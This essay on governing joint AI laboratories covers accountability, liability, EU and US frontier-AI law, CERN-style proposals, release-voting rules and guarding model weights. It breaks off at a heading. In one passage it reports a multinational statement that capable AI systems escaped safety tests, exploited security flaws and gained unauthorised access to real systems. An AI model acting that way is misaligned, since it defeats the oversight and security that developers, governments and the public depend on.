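If somebody alters the published weights of a joint model and uses it to hurt people, the victims will want to know which partners are responsible. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in science, where thousands of people may sign a paper that none of them could check in full.

### Can a group answer for its work?

Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg argued in *Making an Author in Radically Collaborative Research* (2018) that some large projects have no author who can answer for the result. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

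1. To answer for a result, somebody must be able to explain and defend the choices behind it.
2. In a project that spans many sites and specialisms, each member understands only part of the work.
3. Specialists have to make choices that the evidence does not settle, such as how much doubt justifies throwing out a measurement. A strict rule causes one kind of error and a lenient rule causes another, so the choice depends partly on which error the specialist thinks is worse.
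4. People at different sites weigh these errors differently, and nobody can fully reconstruct their choices afterwards.

If all this is true, nobody can vouch for the whole. Combining everyone's partial assurances does not help, because sound parts can still fit together badly. In an AI consortium, one partner might remove nearly all dangerous biology from its data while another keeps most of it to preserve medical knowledge. The team testing the model might wrongly assume that both used the strict filter.

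Particle physicists can reconstruct more of their choices than the argument assumes. ALICE's internal analysis notes, for example, are meant to let a colleague repeat the work. AI developers could keep similar records of how they filtered data and chose tests. But even a complete record would not fully explain why a trained model behaves as it does, so the argument is probably stronger for AI than for physics.

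Other philosophers, including K. Brad Wray and Jeroen de Ridder, would accept the group itself as an author. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible when it faces a moral choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A collaboration with a governing board, internal reviewers and a procedure for correcting mistakes arguably meets these conditions. OPERA, for example, found its faulty fibre connection and corrected its claim about neutrinos, although probably no single member understood the whole experiment.

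A long list of authors does not provide this kind of accountability. *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five functions of authorship, including allocating credit and supporting accountability. A list of 3,000 names can allocate credit reasonably well but still leave readers with nobody to question. If authors withdraw their names, they avoid the blame, but nobody else takes it on. An AI consortium could credit everyone who worked on a model and separately name the institution that answers for it.

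Correction procedures work well when the group can still fix the mistake, but they would do little for someone a model had already injured. That person would want compensation, which requires a defendant that a court can order to pay.

### When there is nobody to sue

ATLAS and CMS have no legal personality, so a victim would normally have to sue one or more of their member institutes. Some national laws would treat the institutes as partners in a joint venture and let the victim claim the full amount from any of them. Others would hold each institute liable only for what it had done wrong, which could be very hard to prove if the harm came from the way their contributions combined. The members could agree among themselves how to divide the cost, but their agreement would not bind the victim.

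A treaty organisation has the opposite problem, since it is a legal entity but may be immune from national courts. CERN's convention leaves immunity to separate agreements with each member state. Those agreements should grant only the privileges, "if any", that both sides consider necessary for CERN's work. The founders of an AI laboratory could therefore negotiate a narrow immunity that protects it from political interference but lets injured people sue. ITER's members similarly made their reactor subject to French nuclear safety law.

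Treaty bodies have substitutes for a court, but most serve insiders. CERN's staff can take employment disputes to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization. Supplier contracts generally include arbitration clauses. Member states that disagree about CERN's convention can go to the International Court of Justice if CERN's Council cannot settle the matter. The Council can also expel a state that breaks its obligations, by a two-thirds majority of all members. It appoints auditors for three-year terms, who examine the accounts mainly to check that spending followed the budget.

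An injured outsider is in a weaker position. The convention does not say where such a person can complain, so that depends on the separate agreements and on whether CERN is willing to waive its immunity or accept arbitration. National courts could do little for opponents of the LHC.

The member states might not have to pay either. If they dissolved CERN while it had a deficit, they would have to cover the deficit in proportion to their contributions. But they made this promise to each other, so a creditor may be unable to enforce it. After the International Tin Council, a treaty body that tried to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, Britain's highest court ruled that its creditors could not claim from the member states.

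### Who is the provider under EU law?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. The provider is the person, public authority or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It counts as the provider even if it charges nothing for the model or is based outside the EU. When somebody uploads a model to a public website, the provider is the uploader rather than the company that runs the site.

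Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these models, if several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which then places it on the market, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". The consortium itself might be the provider instead. Regulators have to assess each case, but the guidelines give no criteria for deciding. A consortium with its own staff, name and legal personality would be a natural candidate. By default, though, OpenEuroLLM's coordinator, Charles University, would be the provider of a model the partners built together.

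This rule gives the regulator one institution to deal with, but the coordinator may have to answer for work it does not control. The coordinator needs the other partners' data records to document the model and the computing centre's cooperation to keep the weights secure. The guidelines give it no right to demand either, so it would have to obtain those rights in the consortium agreement.

All providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They normally also have to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. The law adds further duties if a model poses systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then:

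- notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and misuse

The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run. It expects providers to estimate the amount of computing before that run starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, to notify the Commission at that point. Providers may argue against the extra duties on the ground that their model is less capable than the leading ones, but promising good safeguards does not exempt them. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Its guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice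 can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act has two research exemptions that might cover a university. It does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and development before a model reaches the market. A consortium that published its weights for anyone to use would find it hard to claim that research was the only purpose. It is also unclear how the exemption for work before release fits with a duty to notify the Commission before training. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more guidance on the research exemptions.

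Open release reduces a provider's obligations only for less powerful models. A provider that publishes the weights under a free licence can skip the technical documentation and the information for other developers, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. It gets no exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The licence must also be genuinely open, which would rule out the non-commercial versions of Teuken. BLOOM's licence, which bans 13 uses, would be a closer case because the guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

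Oversight may also be split when a partner builds a product on the joint model. Since July 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has had exclusive oversight of an AI system when the same provider made both the system and its underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). If a university coordinated the model and a company in the consortium built a chatbot on it, they would probably count as two providers, and a national authority might supervise the chatbot.

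### California and New York

California and New York have passed similar laws on the most powerful models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both apply to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report regularly to the state on risks from using their models internally.

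| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempts accredited universities in the state, for academic research |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The details come from AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); a California Legislature analysis of the bill; and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York exempts Empire AI, the state's own research consortium, but only universities in New York, so a Californian or European university whose model operated there would not be exempt. California has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends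 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A large university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year, so it could count as a large developer.

An affiliate is a person or organization that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same owner. Partners in a consortium do not become affiliates just by working together. If five rich institutions set up a new company to train a model, each with a fifth of the shares and none in control, the company would have no revenue in its first year and, on a plain reading, no affiliates. It could therefore escape the heavier duties in both states. Regulators might object, but lawmakers could close this gap more reliably by counting the revenue of everyone who funds the training.

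New York's law handles informal groups better because its definition of a person includes a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could therefore treat even a consortium without legal personality as a single developer. However, the definition covers only nongovernmental bodies, so it probably excludes a government-run computing centre.

New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power AI companies use (StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)).

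Neither law gives victims a new right to compensation. New York's law explicitly creates no right for private individuals to sue but leaves their other legal rights intact. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that others later do with their models.

### A worked example

Suppose three European universities, a company with revenue of $2 billion and a state computing centre train a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. One university coordinates the work, and the consortium has no legal personality. The partners publish the weights under a free licence. Someone outside the consortium retrains a copy to remove its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, and three patients die.

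Before release, the coordinating university is probably the provider under EU law. It has to notify the Commission before the main training run, then test the model, reduce its risks and keep it secure. American law is less clear, because neither state's law specifies who "trained" a model that five institutions built together. If the company did, its revenue makes it a large developer, which must publish a risk plan. The partners can share the model for development and testing without having to file the American reports required at release, since neither state's law counts that sharing as deployment.

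The coordinator must have its EU documents ready when the partners publish the weights, and the model is too large to qualify for the exemption for open licences. Any partner that counts as an American developer must also publish a report on the model by then. A large developer's report must include the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The fourth party takes on few of these duties. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats somebody who modifies a model as its new provider only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Here that would be 10²⁶ operations, far more than anyone needs to remove safeguards. If they could not find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is still a great deal. The American position is again uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's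 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. But both states count the computing used for later modifications as well as for the original training, so a regulator could argue that someone who retrains a frontier model has made one of their own.

After the attack, the coordinator would probably have to report a serious incident to the AI Office and consider what it could still do, although it could not recall the weights. The American partners might have nothing to report. Three deaths are well below the states' threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both states' laws also cover any death that results from unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but a free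 licence authorises such changes.

The families' clearest claim is against the fourth party, who may be impossible to find or may have no money. To win a negligence claim against the partners, the families would generally have to show that the partners should have foreseen such an attack and that publishing the weights contributed to it. The consortium's test results would be important evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes it easier to sue the makers of defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, because victims need not prove negligence. But it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The universities would rely on that exclusion, though the company's plans to make money from the model could weaken their case.

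The families would probably sue the company, because it has the most money, while the Commission would pursue the coordinating university. Another partner may have made the mistake that caused the harm. The partners should therefore agree before training how they will share fines and damages, and buy insurance if it is available. The coordinator should also insist on the right to refuse a release, because otherwise it would be legally responsible for a decision the others could impose on it.

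### A call for mandatory testing

These European and American rules leave much of the testing to developers. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

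They want companies to test models before every release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They have asked UN members to consider creating an international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed levels of ability.

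The call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

The signatories could still require outside testing as a condition of funding joint projects, much as the Wellcome Trust and the NIH required the release of genome data. An international body would be most useful for a laboratory set up by treaty, because the laboratory's member states would otherwise be judging a project they had paid for.

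## Who would decide in the joint frontier laboratories now planned, and does the comparison with CERN hold?

Seven European governments and the European Commission launched a joint AI laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026. It has money and offers of computing time, but the legal body behind it still needs EU approval. Proposals for other such laboratories, some modelled on CERN, contain more detailed rules for deciding on release.

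### A "CERN for AI" run by governments

In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a detailed design for an institute to develop general-purpose AI that people can trust. The institute would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its founding members would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Tiers of membership would let more countries join later without giving all of them access to the most sensitive technology.

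Governments would control the institute through a board with one political representative from each country, each confirmed by a supermajority vote. A country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority of these weighted votes. The Commission might get an extra seat to break ties.

Weighted voting can change who can block a decision. Suppose, as an illustration, that ten countries join, half the votes are shared equally, the other half follow investment, and a major decision needs two-thirds. A country that pays 30% of the cost gets 5% of the votes as a member and 15% as an investor, or 20% in all. One that pays 20% gets 15%. Together these two hold 35% and can block any major decision. If each country had one vote, as on the CERN Council, the same two would hold 20% and could not block a decision on their own.

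The governments' board would have to approve any significant decision to scale up a model or distribute it. Proposals would come from two independent expert boards, one for scaling and one for deployment. If the governments failed to agree, the larger training run or release would not go ahead.

The institute's Executive Director, however, would normally decide whether to stop a run that had already started, because the governments would stay out of daily operations and get a report from management every three months. The governments could replace the director, but a run as long as BLOOM's could begin just after one report and be nearly finished by the next.

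The second expert board would audit whether the institute was keeping to its mission and publish parts of its findings, over which management would have no influence. But the governments would choose the first members of both expert boards, and nobody outside would formally oversee the governments. A minister who wanted the model for the civil service could therefore help decide whether it was safe. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians deliberately, arguing that AI is already political and that a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. Their choice makes it easier to see who holds power, but the people judging the model would still have a stake in the result.

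The design also sets out how the institute would distribute its models, in three stages:

1. It would publish the weights of its early models, so that small firms could build on them.
2. When a model became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to qualified firms, which would help to fund its research in return.
3. When a model raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and run the model for customers on its own computers.

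This is more cautious than BigScience's early commitment to publish BLOOM. But Petropoulos and colleagues expected the third stage to bring in revenue that could exceed the cost of the research, and suggested sharing the surplus among the member countries. Governments would then have a financial reason not to withdraw the models that worried them most, because those models would also bring in the most income.

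They favoured a Joint Undertaking as the legal form. The EU creates these bodies under its main treaty to run research with other partners, and already uses one to buy supercomputers. Joint Undertakings are subject to the EU's courts, so an outsider harmed by one would have somewhere to sue, unlike the Europeans who tried to stop the LHC.

### Other alliances, other voting rules

In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for a partnership beyond Europe. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is addressed to "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that have substantial AI talent and computers. It argues that these countries can save money by training one model together, because training costs the same however many people use the model. Each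 country can then pay for its own use, since running costs grow with the number of users. The paper projects that the most expensive training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028.

Abecassis and colleagues considered and rejected three alternatives. A country that buys access to foreign models can lose it when the seller or its government changes its mind. A national champion would duplicate its neighbours' work and would probably still fall behind. The cheapest choice is to use models with published weights. They accepted that this is good enough for many businesses, but expected security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights once the models became dangerous enough. If they are right, the partnership would face the same pressure over its own model as soon as it caught up.

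The *Blueprint* promises its members collective governance and guaranteed access to AI, but these promises conflict when the partners disagree about how dangerous a model is. A country would join so that nobody could cut off its access, but partners who can withdraw a dangerous model can also cut off a member that wants to keep using it. The founders would have to tell each government which promise takes priority.

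In 2025, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also commented on the design for a European institute, proposed a US-led partnership in which American and allied governments would carry out the largest training runs together with private companies. He argued that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state. He also proposed an international agency to check each country's regulation of advanced AI, and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries the agency had not certified. The threat of losing chips would give the agency a practical way to pressure countries that ignored it. But it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, so the partnership's most powerful member would be the hardest to stop.

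In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, pointed out that people would use advanced AI mainly for commercial purposes, which makes CERN an odd comparison. They looked instead to a commercial precedent, Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States could have tried to build the network alone, but in 1964 it shared ownership with its allies, and MacAskill and Hadshar concluded that both sides gained.

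Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment. At the start, the United States held 61%, Western European countries 30.5%, and Australia, Canada and Japan shared 8.5%. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points more, or 73.5% in total. The United States could therefore block anything but could not pass an important measure alone. Western Europe could also block an important measure if its countries voted together, because the other members held only 69.5%. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40% of the votes.

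Under those rules, a dominant country can keep a veto while its partners still have a real say. They suited satellites because blocking a decision usually only delayed a launch. In a joint AI project, the same rules would let either the United States or a united Europe block a release. If withdrawing a model needed the same majority, either could also keep a dangerous model in use.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes much further, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else, allow narrower kinds of AI to continue, and share the benefits fairly. The consortium would work in great secrecy and put safety first. Hausenloy and his co-authors deliberately left aside whether countries would accept the ban and what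 rules would enforce it.

A monopoly would remove one of the main reasons to rush, since no competitor could release a stronger model first. But it would have to include both the United States and China, and only very intrusive inspections could assure each that the other was not cheating. A monopoly would also eliminate rival teams like ATLAS and CMS, so the consortium would have to recreate such competition internally.

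### What Europe has launched

EFAI almost certainly grew out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. In January 2026, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the launch was due in late March. In February, its backers had still not settled the funding, location or leadership (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). They launched it in December, and work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

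*Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), a statement from the French presidency, names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the founding countries. It describes a non-profit laboratory for research that pays off too slowly for private investors and needs too much computing for universities. The laboratory will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

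That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. Jupiter, a German supercomputer, has 24,000. The private money is €160 million a year, while the institute that Petropoulos and colleagues designed would spend at least €10 billion a year. The public computing time might be worth another €200–300 million a year, at €2 to €3 per chip per hour. On these figures, EFAI could do serious research and train large models, but it could not match the biggest training runs that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2027, at $2.8 billion each. Its founders may not mind, since they want to explore new approaches beyond large language models.

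The founders plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC. The OECD's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025) describes this as a legal form meant to make it quicker and simpler for EU countries to run digital projects together. The 2022 EU decision that created this legal form partly settles who decides. At least three member states must apply to the Commission with draft statutes. Once the Commission approves them, the EDIC becomes a legal person with a director and an assembly of members, which has full decision-making power. Companies can join if the statutes allow it, but the member states must together hold most of the votes. The Commission attends without a vote but can veto decisions on work funded by centrally managed EU programmes. The EDIC must publish the assembly's decisions within 15 days.

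These rules protect EFAI from a takeover by its private partners, at least formally. But the companies are providing most of the cash and could decline to renew it after five years. The duty to publish decisions is a useful start on a public record, but the assembly does not have to publish its evidence or say who disagreed.

An earlier EDIC, the Digital Commons EDIC for open-source software, gives some idea of how this works in practice. The Commission approved it in October 2025. Its five founding states, all of which also helped found EFAI, unanimously approved a director who started in April 2026, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026). Five governments that get on well can easily agree on an appointment, but they would find it harder to agree to withhold a model that some of them wanted to use.

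EFAI also has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of a Polish AI research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) describes a programme, part of the Commission's wider plans, that builds safety testing and benchmarks into the development of advanced models. Tests help only if somebody has the authority to act on a bad result, and at EFAI that authority will depend on statutes that are not yet in force.

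The table compares EFAI with the institute that Petropoulos and colleagues proposed. The EFAI column assumes that the EDIC itself will run the laboratory.

| | Proposed "CERN for AI" | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | EU countries and close partners, such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Seven EU countries, working with the Commission |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | More than €1 billion to start, mostly from companies |
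| Legal form | Joint Undertaking | EDIC, awaiting approval |
| Voting rule | Votes partly weighted by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions | Depends on the statutes, but member states must hold most of the votes |
| Who approves release | The governments' board, on a proposal from experts | The assembly, unless the statutes give the task to someone else |
| Who can stop training | The board can refuse a larger run, and the director handles daily operations | The director or the assembly |
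| Access to weights | Everyone, licensed firms or only the institute, depending on the danger | A general commitment to open science |

### Secrecy and commercial value

CERN is good evidence that governments can keep cooperating on an expensive machine for decades, but it is a weaker guide to how they should handle what a joint project produces. CERN's members gave up little by accepting a duty to publish and a ban on military work, because nobody can use a measurement of the Higgs boson as a weapon.

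AI laboratories could hardly adopt both rules. Abecassis and colleagues want their members to have AI they can rely on for defence planning, so military use is part of the attraction. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* recommended that Europe's new laboratory do security-sensitive work in-house, and warned that foreign spies would try to steal it. EFAI's founders have promised an open laboratory. They can keep both commitments only if they decide early which results to publish and which to guard.

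One reply is that a laboratory can be open about its safety work and still protect its weights. Petropoulos and colleagues proposed that their institute publish safety assessments, disclose what its models can do, even during training, and protect whistleblowers. A team that kept information secret without a security reason could lose its programme. This is sensible, but it does not replace everything that publication does for physics. If a laboratory keeps a model's weights secret, only the people it admits can test the model fully, and the insiders who decide what counts as a security reason may have their own mistakes to hide.

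The planned laboratories also differ from CERN in how much their results could be worth. Particle physicists seldom discover anything a company can sell, so CERN's members have little reason to quarrel over ownership. CERN did produce the software behind the World Wide Web, which had enormous commercial value, but gave it away in 1993. A successful AI model could be worth billions from its first day, and EFAI's founders say they hope to produce a new generation of European start-ups.

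The Centre for Future Generations argued that a non-profit laboratory could avoid the "release or perish" pressure that drives companies, and could hand promising work to private firms once they were ready to pay for it. Non-profit status would probably help in the early years, when researchers were exploring ideas that nobody could sell. It would help less once a start-up was waiting for the weights, especially if one of the laboratory's funders had invested in the start-up. MacAskill and Hadshar's choice of Intelsat is more realistic on this point, since Intelsat's owners expected to make money and wrote their rules accordingly.

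### Speed and copies

The LHC started about 14 years after CERN's governments approved it, so an extra six months over a decision would hardly have mattered. An AI developer can train a model and see competitors overtake it in that time. EFAI will start work about a year and a half after it was first announced.

Supporters can answer that a laboratory that is slow to found can still be run quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues would give each programme director three months to develop and defend a plan, then wide freedom for five to seven years. The Centre for Future Generations also urged the European laboratory to move away from consensus, citing earlier European ventures that had suffered from it. This is good advice for hiring and choosing research, where a mistake wastes some time and money. But if a majority could also decide to publish model weights, it could take an irreversible step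 while several partners still had unanswered objections. CERN's committees did not have to separate reversible from irreversible decisions, since they could reconsider almost anything they approved.

A harder problem is that the partners in an AI project could copy the model's weights in hours, whereas no CERN member state can take away the LHC. The reasoning in the *Blueprint* gives partners good reason to copy the weights, because if each member pays to run the model for its own citizens, the obvious arrangement is for each to have a copy.

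The partners could instead keep the weights in one guarded place and let members use the model over a network, as in the third stage of the plan for a European institute. This would give them something like CERN's control over its beams. But each country would then depend on computers outside its borders, which many governments want to avoid. Depending on a consortium in which a country has a vote is better than depending on a foreign company, but that might not reassure a finance minister or a general. A single site would also attract thieves and spies, and if one of them stole the weights, the partners would lose control of the model just as they would by publishing it.

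### Would a joint laboratory make the race worse?

A well-funded new AI laboratory might push existing developers to move faster and cut corners on safety, a pressure physicists elsewhere did not face when CERN built a larger machine. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to reach the frontier, and perhaps overtake it, to end dependence on the United States and China. Developers in those two countries could see it as one more competitor. Belfield hoped that an allied project would be less adversarial than the alternatives, but China, which would be excluded, might disagree.

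At its present size, EFAI is unlikely to have much effect on the race. Its open research could have more effect, because the companies with the most computers would be best placed to use it. A project with €10 billion a year would be a serious competitor. If it published reliable ways to test and control models, everyone could use them. But if its governments judged it by whether it had caught up, its managers would be as tempted to skip tests as managers in a company.

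People who worry about concentrated power also disagree about whether a joint laboratory would help. American companies control most of the world's AI computing power, so another strong developer would spread that power among more countries. But it would also put a very capable system in the hands of a few governments, which, unlike companies, have police forces and armies. A laboratory run by elected governments would at least have to answer to voters, although voters rarely follow the decisions of an international board. This worry is greatest for a single consortium like MAGIC, because the people it governed could not turn to another developer.

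### Does Europe have what made CERN work?

Sceptics can point out that European governments have been readier to invoke CERN than to copy its arrangements. CERN has one site, one main machine and a steady income from its member states. Petropoulos and colleagues made a similar complaint about the EU's AI Factories, which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. They thought the programme was too small and scattered to build frontier models, and said its governance was not designed for systems that might become dangerous. EFAI addresses part of this criticism by creating a dedicated laboratory. But it will rely on computing time from several national systems, and most of its cash comes from companies for a limited period.

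However, CERN also started small. Its first accelerator began operating in 1957, half a century before the LHC, and its members agreed to build larger ones after learning to work together. EFAI's founders call the current funding a first iteration, so they seem to have something similar in mind.

They have much less time, however. The Centre for Future Generations estimated that the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 each year. At that rate, if developing one costs €1 billion today, it would cost about €12 billion in two years. The projections in the *Blueprint* imply that the cost multiplies by about 2.4 each year, which would still bring it to nearly €6 billion. CERN could grow gradually because the cost of frontier physics research did not double every year.

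One can also argue that a central laboratory is the wrong form for AI. Physicists had to share an accelerator because a fraction of one would have been useless, but AI researchers can test many ideas on a modest number of chips, and nobody knows which ideas are best. On this view, governments should fund many independent, competing teams, because a central laboratory may commit everyone to its director's favourite approach.

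Petropoulos and colleagues accepted much of this, despite the title of their report. They wrote that the institute could not simply copy CERN's research structure. They based their model on ARPA, the American defence research agency whose managers pay outside teams to pursue ambitious ideas. Networks of universities and companies across Europe would carry out most programmes. The institute would keep in-house teams for sensitive research and for scaling up approaches that had worked.

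This division makes economic sense because small experiments are cheap enough for many groups to run, while the final training run is a single large expense that the partners can share. CERN similarly runs the accelerator and leaves the experiments to the collaborations. An AI laboratory could centralise only the largest training runs and the custody of the weights, and leave most of the research to others.

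## What structure would make a joint release decision credible?

If every partner in a consortium has a copy of a model's weights, any of them can release the model, even if the others voted against it. The partners therefore have to agree on how to decide on release and how to prevent any one of them from acting alone. Big science offers precedents for most of the arrangements they would need. But no consortium has combined all of them, so the combination proposed here, and every specific number in it, is inferred from separate cases.

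### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued that when each member of a group can take an action alone, it happens more often than it should. Even well-meaning members will make different mistakes about whether the action is wise, and it goes ahead as soon as one of them is too optimistic. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

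Suppose ten partners have trained a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, independently of the others. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so if any one of them can release the model, there is about a 40% chance that somebody does. Requiring more votes cuts this risk quickly but makes it harder to release a safe model. The table assumes that each partner recognises a safe model 95% of the time.

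| Votes needed out of ten | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Practically zero |
| 6 | 3 in a million | 6 in 100,000 |
| 8 | 2 in a billion | 1.2% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 40% |

Requiring six votes makes both releasing an unsafe model and blocking a safe one very unlikely. Unanimity would block two in five safe models to remove a risk that was already tiny.

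These figures are too optimistic, because real partners would all read the same test results. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a faulty test misleads everyone. With six votes required, the chance of releasing a dangerous model is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000003, or about 2%. No voting rule, not even unanimity, can bring the risk below about 2% as long as all ten partners act on that one test.

A second test that is wrong as often as the first, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the risk to 0.04%. If half the errors had a cause that both tests share, the risk would fall only to about 1%. Once the partners have a sensible majority rule, they gain much more from adding a test whose errors have different causes than from adding more votes.

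### Equal, weighted and double-majority votes

Suppose seven partners fund a project: two national computing centres pay 35% and 20%, a company pays 15%, two research institutes pay 10% each and two universities pay 5% each. A release needs two-thirds of the votes, which means five partners if votes are equal, or partners who together pay two-thirds of the cost if votes follow contributions. A double majority requires both thresholds to be met. EU governments use a similar rule for most laws, which normally need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population.

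The table again gives each partner a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

| Rule | Who can block a release | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of refusing a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Any three partners | 6 in a million | 0.4% |
| Weighted votes | The largest partner alone | 160 in a million | 5% |
| Double majority | The largest partner alone, or any three | 4 in a million | 5% |

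Weighting the votes makes both mistakes more likely, because more depends on one partner's judgement. The largest centre can block any release on its own, and it needs only the second centre and the company to approve one. A double majority stops those three from approving a release by themselves, but the largest centre keeps its veto.

Equal votes work best for release decisions, and physics collaborations have long used them among members who pay very different amounts. The other five partners could then outvote the two centres, which together pay 55%. If the centres refused to join on those terms, a double majority would be a reasonable concession to secure their funding. Weighted votes make more sense for the budget, where a partner's stake matters more than its judgement of danger.

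### Who holds the weights

The partners could keep the weights encrypted at one site and split the key among themselves, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose any two partners should be able to unlock the model. The key is a number, represented by the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each partner receives a different point on that line. Two points are enough to draw the line and read off the key, but one point is no help, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require five partners, the consortium would use a curve that takes five points to determine, so a partner who wanted to release the model alone could not recover the key from its own share.

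Encryption protects the weights only in storage. The site has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever operates the machines could try to copy them. The site should therefore also limit outgoing traffic. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. With a limit of one megabyte per second, copying it would take over 11 days, but the site could still send users more than 100,000 words every second.

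A custodian with its own staff should control the encryption and the network links, even if one of the partners owns the computers. It should take charge before training starts, because a computing centre could otherwise keep a copy of the partly trained model. CERN's control of its particle beams is the nearest precedent, though a loose one. The main drawback is that the host country's government could seize the site. Splitting the encryption key among countries would not help if the model was already running at the time.

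### Tests fixed in advance, and a board to apply them

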